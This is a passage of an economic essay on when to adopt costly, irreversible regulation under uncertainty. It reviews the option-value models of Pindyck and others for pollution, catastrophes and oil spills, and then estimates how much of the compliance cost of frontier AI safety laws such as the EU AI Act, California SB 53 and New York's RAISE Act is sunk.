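So far, the government has known how much pollution there is but not how much harm it will do. Pindyck also studied the reverse case, in which the harm from a given stock of pollution is known but the stock fluctuates at random. He assumed that damage rises with the square of the stock, because with linear damage the fluctuations would average out and make no difference. He again found that more uncertainty raises the threshold, which is now the stock of pollution at which the government should adopt the rule.

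Pindyck's equation allows the stock to become negative. *Environmental Uncertainty and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Saphores, 2002) solves the same problem while keeping the stock at or above zero. When fluctuations are small, the two solutions agree almost exactly. At the highest volatility Pindyck tried, Saphores's threshold is 18.5 million tons, compared with Pindyck's 25.75 million. In this example, Saphores's threshold also stops rising as volatility grows, and it never exceeds twice its level under certainty.

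In Pindyck's version, the shocks to the pollution stock are the same size whether the lake is nearly clean or badly polluted. Saphores then made them grow in proportion to the stock. He had climate change in mind, since a higher concentration of greenhouse gases may make the weather more variable as well as warmer. With this change, enough uncertainty reverses Pindyck's result by lowering the threshold to zero, so the government should cut emissions immediately, however little pollution there is.

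An earlier version of the work, Saphores and Carr's *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, attributes this to expected damage, which grows without limit as volatility increases while the cost of the rule stays the same. When damage depends on the square of the stock, a bad surprise adds more harm than an equally large good surprise removes, so wider swings raise average damage. If shocks also grow with the stock, average damage becomes infinite once volatility is high enough. With Pindyck's numbers, Saphores's formula puts that point at yearly fluctuations of about 28 per cent of the stock.

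This does not prove that irreversible damage has a large option value, because more volatility in Saphores's model also raises the expected harm, so the static test would also favour acting. In Pindyck's main model, more volatility leaves the expected harm unchanged and affects only the value of waiting. The good news principle likewise held only for a fixed average. The extreme result also requires damage that can grow without limit. Still, to settle the timing, an analyst who says that a danger has become "more uncertain" also has to say whether the average has changed.

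When the fluctuations are small, a little more uncertainty can raise or lower Saphores's threshold. Saphores and Carr find that it lowers the threshold when cutting emissions is already attractive, because the lasting damage then matters more than the sunk investment. As the cost of cutting emissions rises, the investment matters more, and added uncertainty can raise the threshold instead.

Governments rarely know the exact state of an ecosystem, though all these models assume they do. Garcia (2024), in *Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy Under Partial Information*, studies a policymaker who must estimate the stock of natural capital (forests, fisheries, clean air) from imperfect readings. In this model, noisier readings make adoption easier to justify. Higher volatility often raises the threshold when the policymaker can observe the stock accurately, but it can lower the threshold when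 she can't.

These findings are hard to transfer to Pindyck's problem because Garcia's policy freezes nature in its current condition. That policy is worth most when nature is doing well, so the policymaker adopts it when the stock is high, whereas a pollution rule or a safety law is worth more when things are going badly. Garcia's paper is stronger evidence that the effect of volatility depends on what the government can observe than it is evidence that poor measurement is generally a reason to act early.

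### Giving each irreversibility its own option value

Pommeret and Prieur thought Pindyck's model should have had an option value on each side, and they set out to build one that did. In their 2009 paper, higher emissions raise output but also add to a stock of pollution. Damage rises with the square of that stock, and the stock's harmfulness fluctuates as θ does in Pindyck's model. As in Kolstad's model, emissions cannot fall below zero, so a government that has let too much pollution build up must wait for it to decay.

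Their calculation begins with that constraint alone. They ask how large a stock the government should be willing to build up, given today's harm, and compare the answer with the stock it would choose if it ignored uncertainty and irreversibility. The better answer is the simple one multiplied by

β/(1 + β)

where β is a positive number that falls as volatility rises. The fraction is always below one. It is the counterpart of Pindyck's multiplier on the other side of the problem, and here uncertainty makes the government more cautious. With the values they choose to represent climate change, including a volatility of 0.2, the fraction is about 0.64, so the government should accept a stock roughly a third smaller.

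As in Ulph and Ulph's model, the effect requires that the government might one day want negative emissions. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003), a working paper from the Norwegian climate research institute CICERO, states the same condition.

Pommeret and Prieur then add a policy with a sunk cost. The government can, only once, pay K per unit of pollution to reduce the stock immediately to the level it wants. The prospect of this clean-up makes polluting in the meantime less dangerous, so it raises the acceptable stock by an amount that depends on K. If K is about 10, the two effects cancel, and a government that ignored both irreversibilities would still choose the right stock. The acceptable stock is larger than this if K is lower and smaller if K is higher.

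In their calibration, they set K at 27.28, the carbon tax for 2005, in dollars per metric ton, under the optimal policy in William Nordhaus's 2007 model of the climate and the economy. At that price, the government should emit less than if it ignored both irreversibilities. The cost of the policy would have to fall by more than half to reverse this result, which they take as a sign that it is robust.

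However, they describe this result inconsistently. In the section that reports the calculation, they say that the irreversibility of pollution has the larger effect when the policy is costly. In the conclusion, and at one point in the introduction, they say that the irreversibility of the *policy* "prevails" and, in the same sentence, that pollution is lower. Those two claims conflict because, as they explain in the abstract, policy irreversibility leads to more pollution. The calculation supports the claim that the irreversibility of pollution matters more at the calibrated cost.

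The model also assumes that a one-off clean-up is possible, which fits few of the harms people call irreversible and weakens the case for caution. If nothing could remove the pollution at any price, K would in effect be infinite, and the acceptable stock would fall to the level implied by the emissions constraint alone, about a third below the simple answer. The published version, *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* (Pommeret and Prieur, 2013), models a different policy, in which the government pays to make the pollution decay faster. It also replaces the calibration with a numerical example. The figures of 10 and 27.28 therefore apply only to the working paper, and the direction of the effects is more reliable than the exact break-even cost.

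### How much risk to run, and when to adopt the rule

Another result in the 2009 paper seems to contradict its main finding. Using the same calibrated numbers, Pommeret and Prieur calculate the threshold at which the government should pay for the clean-up, and it *rises* with volatility, just as Pindyck's does. Over the range of volatilities they plot, damage, measured as the stock multiplied by its harmfulness, must be more than twenty times its level at the acceptable stock before the clean-up is worth its cost.

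So greater uncertainty gives this government reason both to pollute less now and to adopt the expensive policy later. These are separate decisions. Uncertainty increases the danger of being stuck with too much pollution, so the government should emit less in the meantime. It also increases the danger of spending money it can't recover on a policy that turns out to be unnecessary, so the government should wait longer before adopting it.

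Some of the disagreement in this literature comes from conflating the decision about how much to pollute in the first period with the decision about when to adopt a rule. Kolstad's finding that faster learning can raise or lower emissions concerns the first decision, while Pindyck's multiplier concerns the second. One study can find that permanent damage outweighs sunk costs in one decision, another can find the reverse in the other decision, and both may be correct.

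In Pommeret and Prieur's model, the government can reduce emissions at any time without passing a rule or sinking any money. A real legislature usually needs some kind of rule even to reduce exposure for a while, so it has to apply the model's advice to the contents of the rule. Requirements that force companies to commit money for years have to clear the higher threshold. A temporary limit does not, because its cost stops when it expires. A legislature that postpones the expensive part of a law may therefore still have good reason to pass the cheap part immediately.

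## When the harm is a catastrophe that may strike during the wait

In most of the models so far, harm builds up ton by ton, and a government that has waited too long can still stop adding to it. The collapse of an ice sheet or the escape of an engineered virus is a single event, and a rule adopted afterwards is too late to prevent it. Economists describe such a danger by its hazard, the probability that the catastrophe happens within a given period, usually a year.

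In Pindyck's two-period example, waiting ten years was better than adopting the $2 billion rule at once, by $87 million. Suppose that each of those ten years also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $105 billion and that the rule would prevent. The expected loss is $10.5 million a year, or about $87 million over the decade after discounting, which cancels the advantage of waiting. What the government learns in year ten cannot recover that loss. The good news principle, under which only the mild outcome affects the value of waiting, therefore fails, because a worse disaster raises the expected loss from waiting. One could keep the principle by including this loss in the average harm that it holds fixed, but that average would then depend on the severe outcome.

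A possible disaster still doesn't automatically justify acting at once. Suppose the only purpose of a $2 billion rule is to prevent a disaster, there is an even chance that the danger is imaginary, and the government will learn whether it is real in ten years. The rule passes the static test if the expected loss, averaged over both possibilities, is at least $80 million a year. Once the government allows for the option to wait, the threshold rises to about $161 million. If the answer came in two years, the threshold would be about $560 million, because the expected loss over a short wait is small compared with an even chance of saving $2 billion.

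These calculations treat the disaster as an ordinary loss with a small probability. That works only if someone survives to use what has been learned and someone can estimate the loss.

### A hazard that policy cannot change

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* (1998), Narain and Fisher begin with a catastrophe that reduces everyone's welfare to zero forever. In their theoretical model, people can learn only whether the catastrophe will happen, and they learn this when it does. Narain and Fisher conclude that there is no reason to wait for information, because nobody will be able to act on it. In a later version, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (1999), they add that any fixed level of welfare after the catastrophe gives the same results.

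This conclusion applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because scientists can often learn about a hazard from experiments or near misses before it strikes. That information keeps its value as long as people can use it before the catastrophe.

A hazard also lowers how much the future is worth today. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, a dollar a year forever is worth $25. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that everything ends, the same dollar a year is worth $20, as if the discount rate were 5 per cent. In general, a constant hazard p raises the discount rate from r to r + p.

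That can be enough to make a rule fail the static test. If we add to Pindyck's example a 1 per cent yearly hazard that the rule does nothing about, each ton does $286 of expected harm instead of $333, because there may be no one left for it to harm. The rule's benefits fall from $2.5 billion to $1.71 billion, and it now fails the test by almost $0.3 billion.

Narain and Fisher cite a 1994 result by Clarke and Reed that if nothing we do affects the hazard, a higher hazard makes it best to pollute *more* today, because the future we would be saving for may never come. They add that a higher hazard can instead be a reason to cut emissions if pollution makes the catastrophe worse without making it more likely. Similarly, a city can't make an earthquake less likely, but a higher chance of one is still a reason to require stronger buildings.

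### A hazard that policy can reduce

Economists call a hazard exogenous if nothing people do affects it and endogenous if it depends on their behaviour. In the endogenous case, Narain and Fisher let the probability of catastrophe rise with the amount of gas in the air. In their model's long-run equilibrium, the cost of one more ton is then

(h + p′ × V) / (r + δ + p)

where h is the direct harm the ton does each year, p′ is the amount by which the ton raises the yearly hazard, and V is the value of everything the catastrophe would destroy. As before, r is the discount rate, δ the decay rate and p the hazard itself.

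Suppose a catastrophe would destroy $1 trillion and every million tons raises its yearly hazard by 1 in 100,000. Each ton then adds $10 a year of expected loss to the $20 of direct harm in Pindyck's example. If the catastrophe would destroy $10 trillion, each ton adds $100, five times the direct harm. The case for acting therefore depends on how far policy can reduce the hazard, multiplied by how much the catastrophe would destroy. A break-even calculation for frontier AI needs the same two numbers.

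The hazard appears in the formula twice. Its increase, p′, is a reason to pollute less, while its level, p, makes the whole future count for less. The first effect is usually stronger. But Narain and Fisher find that if the chance of survival is already poor and slower decay raises the hazard steeply enough, the permanence of the gas can stop being a reason to cut emissions, and people may do best to consume while they can.

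### Two studies with opposite answers

Narain and Fisher used two numerical models to test which irreversibility matters more when a catastrophe is possible. The permanence of the gas mattered more than sunk capital in the first model, but far less in the second.

The 1998 model runs for many periods. In each period, people receive a fixed income of 10 units, which they either consume, producing gas, or invest in equipment that cuts emissions. A catastrophe may occur in any period, but here people survive and learn from it how harmful the gas is. With the parameters Narain and Fisher chose, a bad catastrophe makes the gas four times as harmful as before and a mild one makes it harmless.

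When the hazard did not depend on the gas, people invested slightly less if they could not resell their equipment, and their consumption rose by less than 1 per cent. They invested more if the gas was longer-lived, and this effect was much larger. With both irreversibilities present, it outweighed the effect of equipment that could not be resold. When the hazard depended on the gas, being unable to resell equipment made no difference, presumably because people have little wish to sell equipment that makes them safer.

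The contrast with Kolstad's earlier simulation is partly a matter of definition. Kolstad counted equipment as sunk if it lasts a long time. Narain and Fisher object that durable equipment may be easy to convert to another use, and count it as sunk only if its owner can't recover the money spent on it. On their definition, sunkness has little effect unless people expect to learn. *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital* (Narain and Fisher 2000) shows that without learning, sunkness doesn't change long-run investment, because an owner who only replaces worn-out equipment loses nothing by being unable to sell it.

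The 1998 simulations also tested rather mild irreversibilities. In the parameter table, the "irreversible" gas decays at 30 per cent per period, compared with 50 per cent for the reversible one, and owners can recover half the value of their "irreversible" equipment. It is hard to interpret the larger effect of one change without knowing whether the two changes are the same size, which is itself hard to judge.

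The second model comes from a working paper by Fisher and Narain (2002), *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*. It takes its economy and climate from Nordhaus's DICE model and covers two decades. The government chooses how much to invest in the first decade. It then learns whether serious warming is under way and, if so, whether the damage is low or high. Fisher and Narain used Nordhaus's survey of experts to set the loss from 3 degrees of warming at between 3 and 4 per cent of world output in the low case and about a fifth in the high case.

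The government would spend about $30 billion in the first decade if it could recover all its investment, and nothing if the investment was completely sunk. Making the gas permanent raised investment only from about $19 billion to about $20 billion. Making the hazard endogenous raised investment slightly under every setting. The abstract of the journal version, Fisher and Narain (2003), also ranks the effect of sunk capital above the effects of the gas's permanence and endogenous risk.

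Fisher and Narain suggest this is because the concentration of greenhouse gases barely changes in ten years, so one decade's emissions can't have much effect on the hazard or on later damage, however long the gases stay in the atmosphere. I think this is right about the model, and it helps identify three assumptions behind the result.

The model ends after the second decade, so it counts none of the harm that a long-lived gas does later. In Pindyck's example with no decay, two-thirds of a ton's discounted harm comes after the first ten years. The loss in the model is also smaller than the high case suggests, because that case's loss of a fifth of world output occurs at 3 degrees of warming, which the survey placed in 2090, and temperatures in the model's second decade would be far lower. The hazard depends on a concentration that hardly changes, and Fisher and Narain had no good estimates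 of the probabilities. They also assumed that, once warming occurs, the chance of high damage doesn't depend on the amount of gas. They acknowledge that relaxing this assumption would strengthen the case for investing, but expect that sunk capital would still matter more.

Their result is probably right within a two-decade model of the climate. It does not carry over to a danger that grows quickly, because a year or two of delay could then greatly increase the hazard, or to a loss many times larger than a share of one decade's output. Even for the climate, Pindyck (2020), in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, considers both irreversibilities real and does not think we know which outweighs the other.

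Fisher and Narain also suggest, based on their numbers, that a government that can choose among several kinds of investment should favour those that are less sunk, and that an endogenous hazard is a reason to invest more in every kind.

### Avoiding the point of no return, or delaying it

Some damage is reversible up to a certain level and permanent beyond it. *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) compares this environmental threshold with an economic threshold, the level of damage at which society finds a policy worth its sunk cost. If the economic threshold is lower, society acts before the damage becomes permanent, so the irreversible damage is avoidable. If the economic threshold is higher, the damage becomes permanent before society finds the policy worthwhile, and Sims and Finnoff call it inevitable.

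Sims and Finnoff study the Asian carp, which people introduced into the Mississippi River. The carp have spread north, damaging commercial fisheries, and the Illinois waterway connects the river to the Great Lakes. According to conventional wisdom, nobody will be able to eradicate the carp once they are established there. The policies for keeping them out have large sunk costs, and Sims and Finnoff ask whether those costs make the invasion inevitable.

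"Inevitable" here is an economic judgement. The fish could be stopped, but at a price society would not yet want to pay. Sunk costs and volatility both raise the economic threshold for acting without changing anything in the lake. In Pindyck's continuous model, they raised it from $16 of harm per ton to $32. If the damage became permanent at $25, a government using the static test would act in time, but one waiting for $32 would act too late. Waiting would be a mistake if the government knew about the point of no return, because it should then count the loss from crossing that point, which would lower the economic threshold.

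A policy that can't prevent the carp from crossing may still delay them. At a 4 per cent discount rate, delaying a $10 billion loss by ten years is worth $3.3 billion, so an analyst who assumes that a barrier stops the carp when it only slows them will overstate its value threefold. The delay may also give someone time to invent a cheaper remedy.

What triggers the tipping point also matters. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims distinguishes tipping points at a critical level of damage from those triggered by a random event. In the first case, a society that has not yet tipped can stay safe by keeping damage from rising, even if it doesn't know the critical level. In the second, it risks tipping every year even if damage stays at today's level. Narain and Fisher modeled the climate tipping point as random because gases take time to have their effect, so people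 could pass a critical level long before they noticed.

Sims writes that the economic irreversibility is often the larger one. He also suggests that some long-running disputes about environmental policy come from different definitions of precaution and different beliefs about how irreversible the damage is.

### Oil spills

Tanker accidents are random events that society survives, and governments have a long record of regulating after them. *Double Hull Phase-In in the Maritime Industry* (Dikos and Sgouridis) cites an estimate that 99.995 per cent of the oil shipped by sea arrives safely. Of the oil spilled in accidents, 95 per cent comes from only 3 per cent of the accidents.

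Pindyck's model fits this case badly. Harm in the model changes continuously, so a government that watches it closely can always act when it reaches the threshold. A large spill makes the harm jump past the threshold, and the calm years beforehand give little warning. Dikos and Sgouridis add such jumps to the model and conclude that ignoring extreme events is misleading, because the government should act earlier when they are possible. As in Saphores's model, part of the effect may come simply from higher average damage.

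Dikos and Sgouridis nevertheless criticize the rule that the United States adopted. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, Congress required new tankers to have double hulls, and required owners to refit or retire existing single-hulled ships by 2015. The law allowed for equivalent designs, but the Coast Guard has not accepted any. They argue that by prescribing one design instead of a performance standard, Congress gave up the chance of finding a cheaper or safer one. They object to the rule's form as much as its date. A performance standard adopted just as early would have protected the coast while leaving shipbuilders free to improve on the double hull.

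### Losses that nobody can bound

All these calculations need an estimate of the loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that for the worst catastrophes, this estimate may depend almost entirely on the outcomes people know least about.

Suppose the chance of losing more than $1 billion is 1 in 100, the chance of losing more than $10 billion is 1 in 1,000, and so on, with each tenfold increase in the loss making it ten times rarer. Each tenfold range, such as $1 billion to $10 billion, then adds the same amount to the expected loss, about $23 million. If there is no largest possible loss, the expected loss is infinite. This is an extreme case of a fat tail. If each tenfold increase instead made the loss a hundred times rarer, the later ranges would add less and less, and the total would be modest.

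Weitzman showed that fat tails arise when people have to infer a system's basic parameters from limited evidence. The tails remain even after people update their beliefs on what they observe. This weakens the case for waiting, because regulators may learn a lot about ordinary outcomes from a few more years of data but almost nothing about the extreme outcomes on which the decision to act depends.

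The main objection, pressed by Nordhaus and others, is that the most dramatic version of the result depends on assuming that the loss of welfare grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. With any limit, the expected loss is finite, and its size depends on where the analyst sets the limit. Taken literally, the argument also implies that society should spend nearly everything it has on any danger whose tail nobody can bound, including asteroids. Nordhaus thought climate change was perhaps not such a case.

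Even if he is right, the choice of damage function still matters. In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, Weitzman asks how much economic assessments mislead when they assume moderate damage and thin tails. The question applies to Fisher and Narain's model, which caps damage at the second of two levels.

### Several catastrophes at once

If one danger could justify spending nearly everything, too little would be left to spend as much on a second. Ian Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) addresses this problem, showing that preventing all of several catastrophes may be a mistake even if preventing each one passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

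In a hypothetical case with five independent catastrophes, preventing any one would be worth as much as a permanent 25 per cent rise in consumption and would cost 15 per cent of consumption. In Martin and Pindyck's framework, with a common assumption about risk aversion (a coefficient of 2), the benefits add up while the costs multiply, because each prevention programme costs 15 per cent of the consumption left after paying for the others.

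| Catastrophes prevented | Benefit × share of consumption left | Welfare (none prevented = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 × 0.85 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.50 × 0.72 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.75 × 0.61 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 2.00 × 0.52 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 2.25 × 0.44 | just under 1.00 |

Society should prevent two. Preventing all five would leave it slightly worse off than preventing none, although each programme looked worthwhile by itself.

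The value of preventing this catastrophe also depends on the other dangers people face. If another catastrophe would leave people poorer, preventing a further loss is worth more, because each dollar matters more to poorer people. A catastrophe that would end everything makes prevention worth less, because the future being protected might never arrive. An exogenous hazard acts like a higher discount rate for the same reason.

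One objection is that these interactions are large only when prevention is very expensive. Few safety rules cost close to 15 per cent of a country's consumption. If each programme in the example cost 0.15 per cent instead, preventing all five would clearly be right, and an analyst who assessed them one at a time would reach the same answer.

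## How much of the cost of complying with frontier AI rules is sunk

In Pindyck's two-period example, acting early was right only if repeal would recover about three-quarters of the rule's cost. Anyone judging a real law has to estimate the share that repeal would recover. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, suggest treating AI regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it, partly because its costs and benefits are too uncertain for standard cost-benefit analysis. Abandoning a rule saves only the money companies have not yet spent, so the value of the option to abandon depends on when they have to spend it.

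The sunk part of a compliance cost is what a company pays in advance, minus whatever it can recover by reselling what it bought or putting it to another use. For example, a company pays at the start for a secure server room that should last ten years. If the legislature repeals the law after one year, the company can stop paying for testers, but it has already paid for nine more years of protection that the legislature no longer thinks necessary.

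### What the laws require

By December 2026, two laws on frontier developers were in force and two more were about to be.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In effect since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Test models with systemic risk, limit the dangers, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days |
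| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Much the same as California's, plus registration, a share of the regulator's costs and a 72-hour deadline for incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Much the same as California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

"Systemic risk" is the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can meet the EU duties by following a code of practice, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can show compliance in other ways. California and New York apply their full duties to companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scope as identical, apart from a few extra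 qualifiers in New York's.

Lawyers disagree slightly about the timetable in Illinois. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start of the audits and some other obligations. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the safety framework also becomes compulsory in January 2028, while the disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in 2027.

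Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to amount to a national standard. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* puts more weight on the differences, especially New York's much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The similarities matter more for sunk costs, because a developer that has written a framework for California can reuse most of it in New York and Illinois, so each further law adds little to its costs. But if Illinois alone repealed its law, the developer would save little beyond the audit fee, because California and New York would still require the rest. The developer could recover most of the money only if all three states repealed their laws or Congress overrode them.

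None of the three states makes developers ask permission before releasing a model. New York's RAISE Act, as published by the State Senate, requires a report before or at the time of release. California's SB 1047, a much stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). Under that bill, a developer could have finished training a model and then found that it could not sell it, losing much of what it had spent on training. The European Commission can recall a model, so EU law could cause a similar loss, but only after a finding against that particular model.

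### The cost compared with a training budget

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, estimates what duties like these cost a developer. The estimates are based on published salaries, interviews with people at AI companies and outside evaluators, and compliance costs from industries such as cars and medical devices. The amounts are in millions of euros per model.

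| Operations used in training | Investment in the model | In-house tests | Outside tests | Documents and quality system | Total as share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 61 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | 234 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | 1,993 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.07% |

A model large enough to fall under the Californian law would be in the last row, where compliance costs about €1.4 million on an investment of almost €2 billion. Compliance costs are a smaller share of the investment for larger models because the investment rises much faster than the cost of testing. In-house tests of the smallest model take five people three months, and the Future Society assumes that each tenfold increase in computing lengthens the work by a third.

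The Future Society deliberately chose some assumptions that raise its estimate. It used San Francisco salaries and supposed that each model fails its first outside evaluation and needs another. The estimate covers Article 28b of a European Parliament draft, not the final Act. That article required cybersecurity, but the estimate has no line for it. It also omits the computing power that tests use and the revenue a company loses if testing delays a release. The Future Society, which was arguing for stricter rules at the time, calls its figures an upper bound. That claim is too strong because those three items are missing.

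The share also looks smaller because The Future Society divides by the full purchase price of the hardware, although a company can train several models on the same chips. If five models shared the hardware, the investment in each would be about €440 million, and compliance would cost 0.3 per cent of that. Compliance costs would have to be thirty times higher than estimated to reach 10 per cent.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has published a much larger number. It estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which the association's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and covers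 state AI laws in general, most of which don't concern frontier developers, so a legislature can't use it to work out what a safety framework or an audit costs.

### What developers would spend anyway

Only the cost that a law adds should count against it. When New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act, they included a finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. They wanted a law anyway because some developers were not publishing enough, or not consistently. The groups that sponsored SB 53 told California's senators that its demands were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The sponsors had an interest in saying so, but companies' published documents give the claim some support. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* collects passages relevant to each measure in a draft of the EU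 code from the frameworks and model reports of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The collection records what companies say they do, and its compilers warn against reading it as a sign of legal compliance.

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, which describes the tests they ran and what they found. If the card contains the information that New York's RAISE Act requires in a transparency report, it counts as that report, and the developer doesn't have to write a separate one.

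The overlap affects the recoverable share as well as the total. A company that guards its models because a thief could sell them will keep guarding them after repeal, so that spending isn't a cost of the law and repeal wouldn't save it. Security and test software are the longest-lasting things a developer buys for safety, and also the things it has the most reason to buy without a law. The law mostly adds reports, filings, fees and audits, which recur every year and stop on repeal, so the added cost is probably more recoverable than the total cost of safety work. The exception is a company that crosses the thresholds without ever having had a framework, because its added cost includes everything the others built voluntarily.

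Besides its monetary costs, the RAISE Act takes away some of a developer's flexibility, but leaves most of it. A developer can drop a voluntary practice at any time, whereas under the Act it can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. It can still rewrite the framework, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days.

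### What repeal would recover

Salaries for testing staff are the clearest example of a recoverable cost. The company can stop paying them by dismissing the staff, but it would more likely move them to other work, since people who can find flaws in one model are useful in building the next. The company would still lose the money it spent recruiting and training them for legal duties.

Testing also needs computing power, which could be its largest cost. One per cent of the hardware for the largest model the Future Society considers is worth about €19 million, almost fourteen times its estimate of the total cost of compliance. But chips used for safety tests can also train or serve models, so if the rules were repealed, the company would recover nearly all of their value. Test software is less reusable, because a set of questions about building pathogens has few other uses. It also goes out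 of date as models improve, which limits how much a company can pay for in advance.

The money spent writing documents is sunk, but the amount is small. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, the source of The Future Society's figures, put technical documentation at €20,000 to €30,000 for an AI system in a high-risk use. It put a quality management system, a set of internal procedures that a company mostly pays for at the start, at about €330,000. Publication can also do permanent damage, since a company can't take back a disclosed trade secret. The RAISE Act reduces this danger by allowing redactions, though the developer has to justify them and keep the full text for five years.

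Incident reporting requires a procedure and someone on call. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write an incident plan, appoint backup staff and rehearse. Most of the cost is staff time, and a company that already responds to security breaches has much of what it needs in place. If the rule were repealed, the company could not recover what it had spent on planning, but it could stop spending on on-call staff and rehearsals.

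The Future Society's figures can be used to estimate roughly what share of the cost of these items together is recoverable. Suppose a developer releases one of the largest models every year, pays €330,000 for the quality system at the start, and spends €1.08 million on tests and documents for each model. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, the quality system is about 1 per cent of the cost of complying indefinitely and about 6 per cent of the cost over five years. Repeal soon after adoption would save the remaining 94 to 99 per cent, far more than the three-quarters in Pindyck's example.

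Security spending could change this result. If a law forced the same developer to spend almost €9 million upfront on security it could not reuse, the recoverable share would fall to three-quarters. If the company counts only the first five years, €1.3 million would have the same effect. These are small sums for a company with a €2 billion model. Much of the spending would be hard to recover because it would pay for months of engineers' work separating networks and restricting who can copy a model, which the company could not resell as it could a server.

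Current state laws largely let developers decide how much money to sink into compliance. The RAISE Act requires a large developer to describe and follow its practices for protecting unreleased models from theft, but it doesn't set a level of protection. A developer that already has strong security can comply by documenting its existing practices and continuing to follow them. A law that set a specific standard, as Congress did when it required double hulls on tankers, would impose far higher sunk costs, and legislators would need to estimate that part of the cost separately.

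The cost of outside audits is recoverable for the developer, which pays each year and would stop on repeal, but less so for the auditors. The closest figure from The Future Society is €410,000 for outside evaluations of the largest model. This is only a rough guide to the price of an Illinois audit, which checks whether a company complied with the law and its own framework, not how dangerous the model is. The Future Society also had no market prices to use, because universities and non-profits were doing most evaluations at the time.

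MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that people in AI safety have about a year and a half to build the expertise and infrastructure that the Illinois audits will need. An audit firm that trains specialists during 2027 is investing in a market that exists mainly because of one state's law. If Illinois repealed the audit requirement in 2029, the firm would lose most of that investment, so it will probably charge developers more in the meantime to cover the risk.

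A delayed release could cost more than all other compliance measures combined. The Future Society expects in-house tests of the largest model to take more than five months. If a developer ran them after training instead of alongside it, its €2 billion investment would sit unused meanwhile. At 4 per cent, the interest alone would be about €35 million, or 25 times the estimate for compliance. The developer could not recover the lost months, but the delay would also have provided safety during them, and repeal would remove the delay for the next model. The lasting loss would be any advantage a competitor gained, such as customers who signed with it and stayed.

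The regulators' own costs are almost entirely salaries. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the governor proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and eight positions at the Department of Justice, for $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that. If the $100,000 difference is the cost of setting up, it is under 4 per cent of the two agencies' combined first-year total. The floor analysis for SB 53 lists another $2.5 million for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill created, but CalCompute is a research programme, not a safety duty.

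New York's RAISE Act makes large developers pay for its administration in proportional shares, so the regulator's salaries are part of those developers' compliance costs. The state is also backing a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate AI systems independently and help review the companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* puts the centre's funding at $55 million in donations and capital. Much of that may go into buildings and equipment, which the university could use for other research if the Act no longer applied.

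### Changes of course in 2026

These estimates describe what repeal would do in principle. During 2026 one government postponed AI rules, another replaced its rules, and two companies stopped and restarted some of their work.

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and medical devices. These duties are separate from the ones for general-purpose models. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, and moved the deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The first deadline had been August 2, 2026, only six days later, so a careful company would already have done most of the compliance work.

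The Omnibus didn't refund what a company had already spent on compliance, but the company will still need the same documents and procedures sixteen months later. If it had spent €360,000 on them, the delay cost it about €19,000 in interest, plus whatever it has to pay to keep them current. Postponement therefore wastes much less than repeal, and the Omnibus is weak evidence about how much repeal would recover. Its effect on behaviour may matter more, because companies that prepared on time ended up slightly worse off than those that did nothing, which may make both slower to prepare for the next deadline.

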